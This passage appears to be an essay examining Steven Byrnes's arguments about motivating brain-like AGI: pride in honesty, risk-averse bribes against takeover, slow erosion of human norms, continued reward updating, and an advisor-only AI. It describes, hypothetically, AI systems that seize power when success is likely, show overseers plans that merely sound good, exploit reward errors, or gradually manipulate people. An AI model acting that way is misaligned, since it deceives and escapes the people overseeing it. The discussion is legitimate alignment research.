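The two disagree about whether human shame works like the used-car-selling agent's penalty for a detected lie or like the fixed penalty for any lie, noticed or not. A penalty for detected lies stops mattering once the chance of getting caught reaches zero, but the fixed penalty still removes the incentive to lie.

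Byrnes examined his own honesty more closely and decided that it was mostly the second kind. He worries about getting caught in a lie even when the other person wouldn't much mind, yet disagreeing with people in public hardly bothers him. He concluded that he mainly cares about being honest and correct. A pessimist could reply, as one reader suggested, that someone who is sure he is right may also expect others to agree with him eventually. That expectation would explain why their disapproval bothers him so little, and it is hard to rule out by introspection.

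Another reader proposed that developers rely on caution instead of kindness. An AI that hated risk would accept a small, certain payment rather than gamble on seizing power. Suppose it values $500 at 63 points and owning the universe at 100. A takeover with a 50 per cent chance of success is worth 50 points, so the AI takes the money. At 99 per cent, the takeover is worth 99 points, so it rebels. The reader would answer that a larger payment could also be worth nearly 100 points. Byrnes replied that the proposal works only while people control what the AI gets. If they check its plans, it has a reason to offer plans that sound good rather than plans that work. If they let it act alone, it can take what it wants without any risk, so the payment no longer deters it.

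He concludes that some motives, like pride in honesty, can survive an extreme imbalance of power, but that they don't arise automatically. They would need the right setup, and he thinks the most promising one starts from a love of understanding. He bases this largely on what he has noticed about himself, and he has never had that kind of power.

### Could the norms wear away?

An AI with both drives would want people to feel good and would also take pride in respecting norms. Byrnes's pessimist fears that the first desire would eventually determine the outcome. Without breaking any norm, the AI might gradually change what people accept, perhaps unintentionally, until they agreed to a future of drugged bliss.

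Suppose people spend all their waking hours undrugged, and each year the AI persuades them to cut this time by 1 per cent. No single year's change would trouble anyone much. After 100 years they would spend 37 per cent of their waking hours undrugged, and after 500 years less than 1 per cent.

The optimist says this assumes that an AI motivated by pride wouldn't consider the long-term result. If the AI can foresee where the yearly changes lead, its respect for people will make it object to the first one. Human culture drifts because nobody is in charge of it, whereas a single superintelligence could plan ahead. The pessimist suspects a trick, since the optimist had called pride safe because it wasn't about outcomes and now needs it to be about an outcome centuries away.

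The optimist replies that Approval Reward leads to desires of both kinds, and that they can fit together in an AI's self-image. An AI could want its life to make a good story, in which it is considerate today and helps people towards a good future. The pessimist answers that the two will sometimes conflict, and that the optimist has given no reason to think the future would matter enough when they do. The optimist admits this but says a plan that might work is better than none.

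The optimist also points out that ordinary people have both sorts of desire and don't force strangers into blissful simulations. The pessimist accepts this for the short term, but thinks human culture may be heading that way in the long run.

Byrnes concludes that the pessimist was wrong to call the problem unsolvable in principle, but that an AI could still fail this way in practice if its desires were badly balanced. This seems fair. Foresight removes the reason to think that erosion is inevitable, but it prevents erosion only if the AI looks for slow changes and cares about what it finds. An AI that enjoyed the results of each small step would have a motive not to look for those changes.

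### Should its sense of good and bad keep changing?

Byrnes argues that a brain-like AGI would learn gut reactions to its own thoughts from rewards or from labels that mark things as good or bad, honest or dishonest. He can't see a safe time to stop updating these reactions.

If the updates continue, the AI's motives will fit the reward function, including its mistakes, more and more closely. Byrnes's *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* describes how such an AI learns to exploit errors and unusual cases, and new technology would eventually create more of them.

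If the updates stop, the AI's reactions stay the same while its understanding of the world keeps changing. Suppose it learned to dislike the thought of anyone dying, and then somebody worked out how to copy a person's mind into a computer. The AI might or might not react to the deletion of one of two identical copies as a death, and nothing would correct its reaction. Byrnes thinks an AI could reach equally disturbing ideas without any new technology, just by thinking hard about philosophy.

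He describes a related dilemma about values. If developers don't fix some values in place, such as the belief that torture is bad, they can't say what the AI will want after its ideas have changed radically. If they do, they rule out moral progress and may end up with something brittle.

For a while Byrnes rejected every plan because it ran into one side or the other of these dilemmas. He now thinks this was a mistake, since human societies face the same dilemmas and would face them even if AGI were impossible. If he had to choose, he would mostly let the updates continue and leave the values unlocked, as people do. He would also have the AI think about new technologies and discuss them with people before anyone built them, to delay some of the trouble. He would trust the AI to use foresight to protect the values it considered important.

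A reader suggested this might work if the AI predicted where a change to itself would eventually lead and rejected the change if it led to torture. The AI would also need some willingness to defer to what people said, or it might defend whatever arbitrary preferences it started with.

Continued updating makes the problem of power harder. Each time the car seller told an accidental lie and earned 10 points, its distaste for lying weakened. If the updates never stop, the same thing may happen for years to a powerful AI that nobody can catch. Byrnes's pessimist had this in mind when he doubted that anyone could build an AI whose pride didn't need real people to keep it honest. The AI could use its foresight to prevent this, but only if it already wanted to stay honest.

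### If people can do it, can a human-like AI?

Byrnes justifies the approach by arguing that if people can bring about a good future, a sufficiently human-like AI probably can too, and that if people can't, humanity is in trouble whatever anyone builds.

The second half is hard to dispute, but the first half depends on what "sufficiently human-like" covers. If people reach a good future, they will do it as billions of individuals who argue, restrain each other, grow old and hand over to others. Byrnes expects a superintelligence that could take control by itself, which would put it in a situation no human has been in, even if its mind closely resembled a human mind.

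Suppose great power would corrupt one decent person in ten. If five such people rule by majority vote, the chance that power corrupts at least three of them is about 0.9 per cent, compared with 10 per cent for a single ruler. This assumes that one member's corruption doesn't make another's more likely. Five copies of one AI would be no safer than a single ruler if whatever corrupted one copy corrupted them all.

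Developers would have some advantages over a country choosing a ruler. They could leave out spite and test many versions of an AI before giving any of them power. But tests of an AI with little power can't directly show what it would do with a lot of power, and Byrnes himself says that human experience is a limited guide to a world with superintelligence.

Byrnes's favourite plan is meant to avoid the problem by having the AI advise people and leave the decisions to them. The AI must care about the future enough to think hard about how to protect it, but not so much that it escapes and takes charge. Byrnes's pessimist thinks this is a contradiction hidden by vague language. Byrnes tentatively disagrees, because some people do care about the future this way and are content to give advice. But none of those people could have taken over the world if they had tried.
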